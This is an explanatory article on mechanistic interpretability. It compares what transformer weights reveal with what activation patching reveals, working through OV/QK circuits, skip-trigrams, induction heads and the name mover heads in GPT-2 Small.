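# Weight-based and activation-based evidence for the role of a transformer component

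## What weights show and what running the model shows

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and scores every word or word fragment that might come next. Training sets the model's parameters, called weights, which then stay the same for any input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how such a network gets from the text to the scores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. In much of the field's published work, researchers assign a role to a component, or part, of a network. For example, they may say that an attention head "copies names" or that a feature "detects French". A role is a stated rule for when the component acts and what effect its output has.

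Researchers support claims about a component's role with two kinds of evidence. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a paper on the image-and-text model CLIP, distinguishes activation-based interpretability, which studies how a model responds to inputs, from weight-based interpretability, which inspects the weights directly. Researchers get weight-based evidence by multiplying and sorting parameters, without using a prompt. They get activation-based evidence by running the model on chosen inputs and observing or changing its activations, the values computed inside it.

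The argument for using weights as evidence is that, unlike activations, they do not depend on someone's choice of prompts. *Weight Oracles* (2026) calls activation-based methods "fundamentally reactive" because they need a run on specific inputs, so they cannot reveal a hidden behaviour unless the investigator already knows which inputs to probe. This criticism is fair, but it does not follow that the weights of one component tell a reader what the component will do on every prompt. Most of the difficulty lies in predicting that behaviour from the weights.

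### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

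A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Researchers also assign roles to features, which are directions or learned units in the activations that are each supposed to represent one concept. The learned units often come from a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input.

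At the end of the model, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. For example, a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable.

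### An attention head as two matrices

Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. A head multiplies each x_j by a value matrix, W_V. For a destination position i it mixes the results, giving position j the weight a_ij, and then it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix, W_O. All of this fits on one line:

output at i = sum over j of a_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The attention weights a_ij come from a separate calculation. The head multiplies x_i by a query matrix, W_Q, and x_j by a key matrix, W_K, and the dot product of the results is the score for j. Softmax then turns the scores for position i into weights that sum to 1. In GPT-style models, position i attends only to itself and to earlier positions.

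Elhage and colleagues drew attention to how cleanly the two halves come apart. W_V and W_O never act separately, so a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, can replace them, and this matrix alone decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere. In the same way W_QK = W_Q^T W_K alone decides the scores. If the head reads plain token embeddings, both matrices become tables over the vocabulary:

- The QK circuit, W_E^T W_QK W_E, holds one score for each pair of tokens, the one that attends and the one it attends to.
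- The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, holds one column for each token. The column lists how far full attention to that token raises or lowers every logit.

A head that copies in the simplest sense has an OV circuit with large positive entries on the diagonal, so attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one OV circuit is a matrix with about 2.5 billion entries. That is too many to check by eye, so people search for the largest entries or use a summary such as the matrix's eigenvalues.

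Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. If the model has attention layers but no MLP layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and in a one-layer model the OV circuit is exactly what each head contributes to that function. This result leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors before each layer. Layer normalisation can be folded into the neighbouring weights except for a scaling factor that varies with the input. In a real model, an entry of 3 in the OV table therefore indicates the direction and relative size of a head's effect more than a change of exactly three logits.

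The QK table needs more careful interpretation. A single score has no meaning on its own, because softmax compares it with the scores of the other tokens in the context. Elhage and colleagues note that scores are also not comparable between different query vectors.

The weights also show how components in different layers are directly connected. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers read the sum, so multiplying an earlier component's output weights by a later component's input weights gives the direct connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call this product a virtual weight. It exists for any such pair of components, however many layers lie between them, but the connection may not be useful. Virtual weights between interpretable components are called interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

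### Changing activations in a running model

The easiest activation-based evidence to collect is observational. A researcher runs the model on some text and looks at where a head attends. This doesn't show whether the head affects the output, so researchers also intervene. The crudest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

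Ablation cannot separate the many things a component may be doing. The prompt "The Colosseum is in" is in English, is about a particular landmark, and is a statement of location. Ablating a component makes the answer worse if the component matters for any of these. Activation patching narrows the question by using a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect. *PatchLens* (2026), which tries to explain such tools to non-experts, describes the method as using two prompts and three forward passes (runs of the model from input to output).

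In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda (2023) works through an example in which the language model GPT-2 Small must name the person who receives something.

1. Take a sentence that breaks off just before the recipient's name, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". This is the clean prompt. Run the model on it and save the activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the bag and the right answer is "John".
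3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds as normal.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved. The usual yardstick is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To compare effects across places and prompts, researchers rescale the result. With D for the logit difference in each run:

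normalised effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that grade answers, uses a similar scale, where 1.0 means the patch completely removed the model's preference between two completions.

Nanda patched the residual stream in this way at every layer and position. Up to layer 7, the information about who was giving was at the second mention of the name. Across layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last token of the prompt.

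A patch can score 0.5 on this formula without carrying any information about Mary. If the clean difference is +3 and the corrupted one is −3, a patch that only destroys the model's preference between the two names brings the difference to 0, which is halfway. Using a single pair of prompts also adds noise. Nanda found that a fixed bias in GPT-2 Small raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", when the whole difference under study was about 3. He removed the bias by averaging over mirrored pairs of prompts.

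The direction of the swap also matters. Patching clean values into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into a clean run ("noising") tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. If a late component needs the output of two earlier heads, restoring one head in a corrupted run has no effect because the other is still wrong, but corrupting either head in a clean run breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one fixes the answer but corrupting one has no effect, so a researcher who tried only noising would conclude that neither matters.

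Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When one important head in GPT-2 Small is ablated, backup heads that had contributed little replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation would still detect the original head's effect but make it look much smaller than it was.

A patch also disturbs every component downstream of it. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, f_0 and f_1, each of which adds its output to its input. Written out, the network computes

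f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Path patching feeds the corrupted input to some of these copies and the clean input to the rest. To test whether f_1 uses f_0's output, a researcher corrupts only the copy that passes through f_0 and then f_1. Ordinary patching cannot isolate a single path in this way. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a head may affect the output through a second head, or it may affect the output directly while the second head only amplifies or dampens the signal. Patching whole components gives the same result in both cases.

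### What a single patch establishes

A successful patch shows that the patched activation has an effect on a particular pair of prompts, as measured by a particular metric, and each of these limits matters in practice.

Patching is designed to trace only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that handle the person but misses any that represent that the answer should be a country, because those behave alike in both runs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows how the choice of corrupted prompt changes the ranking of components for the same John-and-Mary task in GPT-2. When the corrupted prompt comes from a symmetric replacement of tokens, none of the four induction heads in the known circuit (heads that continue repeated text) ranks in the top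 26. When the corrupted prompt has three different names, so that no name repeats, one of those four heads ranks second, even though the weights are the same.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied the metric and the method of corrupting the prompt on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that these choices could change the interpretation of the results. They also found tentative evidence that some corruptions put a model into states unlike any it reaches on ordinary text, and they suspect that conclusions drawn from those states are unreliable.

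A patch does not show what a component computes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say explicitly that localisation identifies which parts matter for a behaviour and does not explain their computations. *Weight Patching* (2026), which swaps parameters between two related models, treats activation patching as a way to find where information takes effect during a run, and evidence from parameters as a way to find its source.

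Using more prompts makes a narrow test broader. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the results of interventions as statistical estimates over populations of inputs and interventions, so sample size matters. But a larger sample still covers only the distribution it was drawn from. Heimersheim and Nanda write that patching results do not describe behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits found by existing methods depend strongly on the chosen dataset and often fail to transfer beyond it.

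Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by its average unexplained effect. They replace everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis with values from another input, measure how much the output changes, and take the mean over the dataset. They warn that this mean can be small even when the effect on a few inputs is very large. Where rare failures matter, they suggest using the maximum instead, but the maximum over a sample can miss larger effects on inputs outside it.

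### What one component's weights leave open

A model's weights together fix its logits on every input, so in principle they determine all of its behaviour. But researchers read one head or one feature at a time, which leaves three things open.

Interpreting a component's weights requires an assumption about which vectors reach it. The table W_U W_OV W_E assumes that the head reads raw token embeddings, which is true in the first layer of an attention-only model. A head in the second layer reads the embeddings plus whatever the first layer has added, and Elhage and colleagues show that its QK circuit has extra terms, one for each way earlier heads can feed its queries and keys. An early MLP layer may change the vectors so much that researchers replace the raw embedding with an effective embedding, the token's vector after the first MLP layer, before they interpret other weights.

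*Circuit Insights* (2025) gives an example from a larger model. The paper's method relies on weights, assuming that the strongest connections between features tend to hold across contexts, and compares these connections with the ones active on one prompt, "The team completed all". For one feature in layer 20, the tokens with the largest weights were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which the paper calls essentially random and no reflection of what the feature does. The feature fires because of strong input from an earlier feature, and the weight between the two was very large. Looking only at the feature's weights to the vocabulary would have missed this connection, and running the model was necessary to show which of the two readings to believe.

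The effect of a head or feature also depends on whether the head attends or the feature fires. A column of the OV table shows how much each logit would change if the head attended fully to a given token. The head's actual attention to that token depends on every score in the context, so no single entry of the QK table determines it. A feature's output weights are conditional in the same way, since they have no effect unless the feature is active.

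A head's own weights don't show what the rest of the model does with its output. The OV circuit covers only the direct route from the head to the logits, but later layers read the same residual stream and may amplify or cancel what the head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads exist to clear space in the stream. For example, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, which would subtract whatever they detect. Elhage and colleagues also note that a head may have a weight of zero for some token because another head already attends to that token and does the job, which can't be seen from the first head's weights alone.

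Running the model closes all three gaps at once, for the prompt in question and no other.

### How far a claim can reach

The claim "this head copies" means different things depending on the range of inputs it covers. The narrowest version covers only the prompts someone tested. A wider version covers the training distribution, the kind of text the model learned from, and is statistical, so it allows rare exceptions. A claim about every token in the vocabulary concerns the entries of a table such as the OV circuit, including those for tokens that hardly ever occur. A claim about every possible input covers any sequence of tokens that fits in the model's context window, including nonsense.

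A result that holds for every token does not imply one that holds on ordinary text, or the reverse. A table can be right for every token and still leave out how tokens compete for attention in ordinary text, while a result on ordinary text may not cover thousands of rare tokens. Checking every input is also much harder than checking every token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 columns, which a computer can check in moments, but it gives 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens.

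A made-up head with a vocabulary of three tokens shows how the scopes come apart. Suppose that the head sits in a one-layer model, reads raw embeddings, and is the only thing that writes to the logits. That closes two of the gaps by assumption and leaves only attention. Suppose too that the scores depend only on the token attended to. These are the head's complete QK and OV tables, with the OV circuit's columns laid out as rows:

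| Token attended to | Attention score | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B | Change in logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| C | −8 | +4 | 0 | −2 |

A researcher using prompts made of A and B might take "A A" as the clean prompt and "B B" as the corrupted one. The logit of A minus the logit of B is +3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Patching the head's clean output into the corrupted run brings the difference back to +3, a normalised effect of 1. Every further prompt pair of this sort fits the same rule, so the researcher concludes that the head copies.

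The OV table shows the exception straight away. Attending to C lowers C and raises A, and no prompt was necessary to find that out. The QK table then seems to make the exception harmless. With one A and one C in the context, the share of attention that goes to C is

exp(−8) / (exp(2) + exp(−8)) = 1 / (1 + exp(10)) ≈ 0.000045

and the logit of C falls by about 0.00009. Further patching would back this up. On "A A" and "A C" the head's output is so nearly the same that the logit of A minus the logit of C differs by only 0.00014. Someone holding both tables and a set of mixed prompts could reasonably decide to ignore the bottom row.

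When the context is C alone, C gets all the attention despite its score of −8, because attention must sum to 1. The head then lowers C by 2 and raises A by 4, which is the opposite of copying. In a model where each position sees only itself and what came before, this happens at the first position of any text that opens with C. C can also get substantial attention through repetition. About 22,000 Cs together get as much attention as a single A, and a long context window could hold that many.

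The claim that this head copies is true on the prompts tested. Whether it is true on the training distribution depends on how often a text opens with C, and if that happens once in a million texts, an average over the data will not show it. The OV table shows that the head does not copy every token. The head does not copy on every input either, but a narrower claim holds, and establishing it requires both tables and the softmax. In any context with at least one A or B and no more than 100 Cs, the Cs together get less than half a percent of the attention. This bound holds for every such input, whether or not anyone has run it.

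## Copying and induction heads in attention-only models

The three-token head was easy to check because it read raw embeddings and nothing else wrote to the logits. The closest real models are the transformers studied by Elhage and colleagues, which had no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. They typically had 12 heads per layer, 64 dimensions per head, and a context window of 2,048 tokens. If we ignore biases and layer normalisation, we can turn the weights of a one-layer model into tables over the vocabulary using only algebra.

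### Path expansion of a one-layer model

Write t_j for the token at position j as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place, so that W_E t_j is its embedding. Each head h adds its output to the embedding at position i, and the unembedding matrix turns the sum into logits:

logits at i = W_U (W_E t_i + sum over h and j of a^h_ij · W_OV^h W_E t_j)

Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + sum over h and j of a^h_ij · (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

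Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one path from the input tokens to the logits. The direct path, W_U W_E, depends only on the current token, so it can at most reflect which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head and contains that head's full OV circuit, multiplied by the attention the head pays to each position.

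These models add positional information just before the query and key matrices, so it enters only through the attention weights and is absent from the OV tables. A few heads attend mainly by position, for example to the current or previous token, so a QK table over tokens gives little information about them.

### Skip-trigrams and their errors

Combining one entry from each table gives a rule about three tokens: a destination token, an earlier source token it attends to, and a possible next token whose logit changes as a result. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram because any amount of text can separate the source from the other two. In "keep … in mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in" and the next token is "mind".

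"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examines large entries in the tables and finds that most heads in its one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. These heads attend back to tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the logits of those tokens. Some entries make sense only given how the tokenizer splits text into tokens. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one, and some heads attend from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Other skip-trigrams store facts, such as one that raises the logit of "nes" after "Israel … K", as in "Knesset".

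The same tables expose mistakes. Within one head, the destination affects only how much attention goes to the source, and the source alone decides which logits rise. Suppose that attending fully to "keep" raises "mind" by 4 and "bay" by 3, and that "in" gives "keep" half of its attention while "at" gives it 0.4. With these made-up numbers, the head contributes the following:

| Text so far | Attention to "keep" | Change in logit of "mind" | Change in logit of "bay" |
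|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| keep … at | 0.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 |

The head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, but it also does the same for the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Different weights would not avoid this, because the effect is a product of two factors, neither of which depends on all three tokens. A researcher can predict these errors from the weights without running the model on the incorrect phrases, but would miss them by testing only the two correct ones.

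That prediction concerns one head's contribution. The direct path could partly hide the error by making "bay" more likely after "at", but it would do so after every "at", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues say their published examples are slightly cherry-picked but such errors are very common. They had not measured how much the errors hurt the model's performance.

A list of skip-trigrams also leaves out competition for attention, which Elhage and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Suppose a text has "red" or "blue", then "cat" or "dog", then a colon, and the next token is "yes" for a red cat or a blue dog and "no" for a red dog or a blue cat. If every earlier token adds a fixed amount to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", the sum for "red cat" and "blue dog" equals the sum for "red dog" and "blue cat". The task requires the first sum to be positive and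 the second to be negative, so fixed contributions cannot solve it.

Two heads in one layer can solve this task. The first attends to "blue" whenever it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the animal, raising the logit of "yes" for a cat and "no" for a dog. The second head does the same with "red" in place of "blue", but raises "no" for a cat and "yes" for a dog.

### Two tests for copying

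Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise an OV table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that a weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. Most such combinations have positive and negative parts, for example singular and plural words, so attending to a word of one kind raises the logits of that kind and lowers those of the other.

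Copying therefore requires positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables directly.

The test is cheap. Each head passes everything through 64 dimensions, so its OV circuit has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, and they are the same as those of the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. But 64 numbers cannot record what happens to each of 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. Two tokens are enough to construct a case:

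| Token attended to | Change in logit of A | Change in logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | −3 | +4 |

Both eigenvalues are positive (1 and 2), yet attending to A lowers A's logit. This can happen because the two eigenvectors are only about 11 degrees apart. If they were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that attending to a token raised its logit.

The diagonal of the table shows the exception, since it lists each token's effect on its own logit, here −1 and +4. The diagonal entries always have the same sum as the eigenvalues (here 3), so the two tests agree on average but can disagree about individual tokens. In the trained heads, the diagonal entries tended strongly to be positive. A positive entry doesn't prove that a head copies, because attending to a token may raise another token's logit more. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest also counting how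 often attending to a token raises its own probability the most, or puts it among the few tokens raised most, to allow for variants with a capital letter or a leading space.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* does not treat any of these tests as a complete definition of copying. It describes heads in slightly larger models that copy gender, number and tense from nearby words, which is copying in some sense, though not of individual tokens. The eigenvalue result supports the claim that a head copies on average over the vocabulary, with very rare tokens counting as much as "the".

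### How one head feeds another

Following the 2021 framework, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which a later head can use an earlier head's output:

- Q-composition: the later head's query matrix reads the output, which changes what the head attends to.
- K-composition: its key matrix reads the output, which changes how well a position matches a query.
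- V-composition: its value matrix reads the output, which changes the information that the head moves.

Elhage and colleagues measured the strength of each connection from the weights. They used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For K-composition the score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

with W_QK from the later head and W_OV from the earlier one. They subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape. In the published diagram of one two-layer model, only K-composition stood out, and it linked a single first-layer head to several heads in the second layer. That first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token.

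The diagram was wrong because a software library the team had written to speed up its calculations moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top right corner, B has a single 1 in its top left corner, and all other entries are 0, then BA has norm 1 while AB is all zeros.

The faulty calculation measured something close to what the team was looking for, namely how much a later head's queries draw on the directions in which the first-layer head writes. It therefore revealed the connection to the previous-token head but hid others. The corrected diagram keeps that connection and also shows that two of the second-layer heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The error had made the circuit look simpler than it was, and weight-based evidence can mislead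 in this way if the wrong matrices are multiplied or the order is wrong.

### The induction mechanism

The second-layer heads in this circuit are induction heads, which continue repeated text. If token A was followed by token B earlier and A has just appeared again, an induction head raises the logit of B. For example, suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". After the name has appeared once, an induction head raises the logit of "urs" when the text reaches a second "D".

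1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from the earlier "urs" to the "D" before it. This adds information about "D" to the residual stream at the position of "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current "D" and a key from every position so far. The key at "urs" contains the information about "D", so it matches the query.
3. The induction head attends to "urs", and its OV circuit raises the logit of "urs".

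If there is no earlier "D", the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and writes almost nothing.

The trick is that the key describes the token one place back. Written out with W_QK from the induction head and W_OV from the previous-token head, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j contains the term

t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_OV W_E) t_(j−1)

The matrix in brackets is another table over the vocabulary, which compares the current token with the token before position j. For induction, this table must match tokens with themselves, and the head's OV circuit must copy.

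Elhage and colleagues checked both requirements with the eigenvalue test, and every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both. They argued that this result was not circular, even though they had picked out these heads for their high K-composition, because a large composition score does not imply positive eigenvalues. This is true even of the faulty score, since reversing the sign of a head's key matrix would reverse the sign of every eigenvalue in the matching table but leave either version of the norm unchanged.

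They also ran the model on a sequence of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, with the whole sequence repeated three times. Such text is far from anything in the training data, and knowing which words usually follow which does not help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one.

The weight-based and activation-based evidence support each other unusually well here. The weights show that the matching and copying tables have the right form on average over the vocabulary, and the test on the random sequence shows that the parts work together on input that would never appear in the training data. Neither establishes the claim for every input. The previous-token head also attends somewhat to the current token and the token two places back, and when a token has occurred several times with different successors, the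 softmax divides attention among them. A proof covering every input would have to bound all of these effects at once, and researchers have attempted such proofs for small models.

### Virtual attention heads

V-composition adds terms to the path expansion. When a second-layer head moves information that a first-layer head has already moved, the pair acts like one head with its own attention pattern and an OV matrix equal to W_OV (later) times W_OV (earlier). Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. A model with two layers of 12 heads each has 144 virtual heads, and we cannot tell from the weights alone whether it is safe to ignore them.

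Elhage and colleagues ablated whole classes of paths and recorded the loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next.

1. They ran the model and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed, saved each head's output, and added zero to the residual stream in its place. The loss now came from the direct path alone.
3. They ran it a third time and added the outputs saved in step 2. The heads had computed those outputs from raw embeddings, so this run included paths through one head and no more.
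4. They repeated the procedure with the outputs from step 3, which brought in paths through two heads.

The difference between successive losses measures how much each class of path reduces the loss. Paths through two heads reduced it only slightly, so the researchers set virtual attention heads aside. Among paths through a single head, those in the second layer helped more. The previous-token head could still be essential, because the fixed attention patterns preserve what it contributes through K-composition. Measuring only its direct effect on the logits would miss this contribution, which is its main function.

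This justification comes from activations, so it holds on average for the text the researchers used, and a virtual head could still matter on a few inputs. Elhage and colleagues also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, since the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

### What the simplifications cost

The largest omission from attention-only models is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than the remaining third of a normal model, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. The path expansion stops at an MLP layer because the layer contains a non-linear function, which can't be multiplied through.

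Layer normalisation is a smaller problem, but its variable scaling factor reweights whole groups of paths, which makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different sets of layers. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. For its analysis of weights, the paper avoids this problem by converting trained models to run without layer normalisation, so that the residual stream splits into separate additive parts.

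Even the one-layer model is hard to grasp as a whole. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of it to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, who can understand each step but can't keep the whole thing in mind. Heads can also substitute for one another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers suggestive evidence that heads commonly share roles, since it finds value and output weights that are specialised but spread across several heads.

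### Composition scores and induction heads in larger models

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, later pointed out that the composition score gives most weight to the directions in which the two matrices are largest, so a few strong directions can outweigh a broad overlap. Routine preprocessing of the weights also changes the score substantially. Their alternative, the projection kernel, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the 64-dimensional space that the earlier head writes to and the one that the later head reads from. It does not depend on the magnitude of the weights in each direction.

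In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large between the main induction head and both of the previous-token heads that feed it, and small for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of the two previous-token heads. In GPT-2 Small, which has MLP layers, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each measure identifies the 36 heads, out of 144, with roles known from the John-and-Mary task, including name mover heads. On a scale where perfect detection scores 1, the projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have known roles, so the composition score did hardly better than chance.

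That comparison may slightly underrate the composition score. The labels come from running the model on one kind of prompt, and, as Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge, the score may detect connections that this task doesn't use. They also tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters. Still, a high composition score in a model with MLP layers is at best a reason to investigate a pair of heads.

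Later evidence has supported the induction mechanism more than the score that first suggested it. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how far their behaviour differs from what token types and co-occurrence statistics would predict. Three induction heads are in the top twenty, while the previous-token heads that feed them are near the bottom. This fits the two-layer model, where the previous-token head behaves much the same in any text, while the induction head's attention depends on what is repeated in the text.

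The importance of induction heads is more doubtful. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues wrote that large models form many induction heads, and that these appear to be a central driver of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the text to predict later ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, much as in the original check, and compared them with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of a task and can make a model perform it without worked examples.

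Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in behaviour, so Yin and Steinhardt ablated each group while sparing the top heads of the other. They then tested the models on a new question after ten worked examples of a task. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it sharply. Earlier work had used a different measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank with size. Both results are compatible with the mechanism found in the weights, but how much a model relies on that mechanism depends on the task and cannot be determined from an induction head's weights.

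Induction heads in larger models can also match tokens that are not identical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. They found induction heads in early layers that often copy literally and others in middle layers that match loosely. One middle-layer head attends from the end of "gleam", in a poem, to the line break after "dream". Its QK side pairs features for similar vowel sounds, while its OV side copies the line break as a literal induction head would. A test that checks only for repeated tokens misses such heads.

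K-composition also appears in this model, in a form that token tables cannot show. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written features for Zambia at the "a" position, where the later head's keys read them. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

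## Name mover heads in GPT-2 Small

In the attention-only models, researchers read the weights first and then ran the models as a check. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first used patching to find the heads that determine whether GPT-2 Small predicts John or Mary, and then checked the weights to see whether those heads copy.

The John-and-Mary task is called indirect object identification. The repeated name, John, is the subject, and the correct answer, Mary, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

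### Tracing the answer back from the logits

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and looked for heads that affect the answer without going through another head. They introduced path patching for this purpose:

1. Run the model on a prompt and on a copy in which three unrelated names replace the original ones. Save the output of every head from both runs.
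2. Run the original prompt again with every head fixed at its original output, except the head under test, which gets its output from the three-name copy. Recompute the MLP layers.
3. Measure how much the logit difference between the two names changes, and average this over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The three-name copy keeps the grammar but repeats no name, so nothing in it marks one name as the answer.

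Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, 0.59 of these heads' attention was on the indirect object. The more they attended to a name, the more their output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 prompts. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

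Replacing the output of head 10.7 or 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These negative name mover heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model avoid overconfident predictions. Later work found that 10.7 lowers the logits of tokens the model was about to repeat.

### The copy score

All of this evidence came from the templates. To check whether name movers copy names more generally, Wang and colleagues tested the OV matrices separately from attention:

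1. Take a name in a sentence and read the residual stream at its position after the first MLP layer. This is the name's effective embedding.
2. Multiply it by the head's W_OV. The result is what the head would write if it gave the name all of its attention.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and multiply by W_U, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

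The copy score is the percentage of successes over 1,000 samples. All three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%. For the negative name movers, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix before running the test. These heads then scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. A random ranking of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would succeed about once in 10,000 tries, so even 12% is far above chance.

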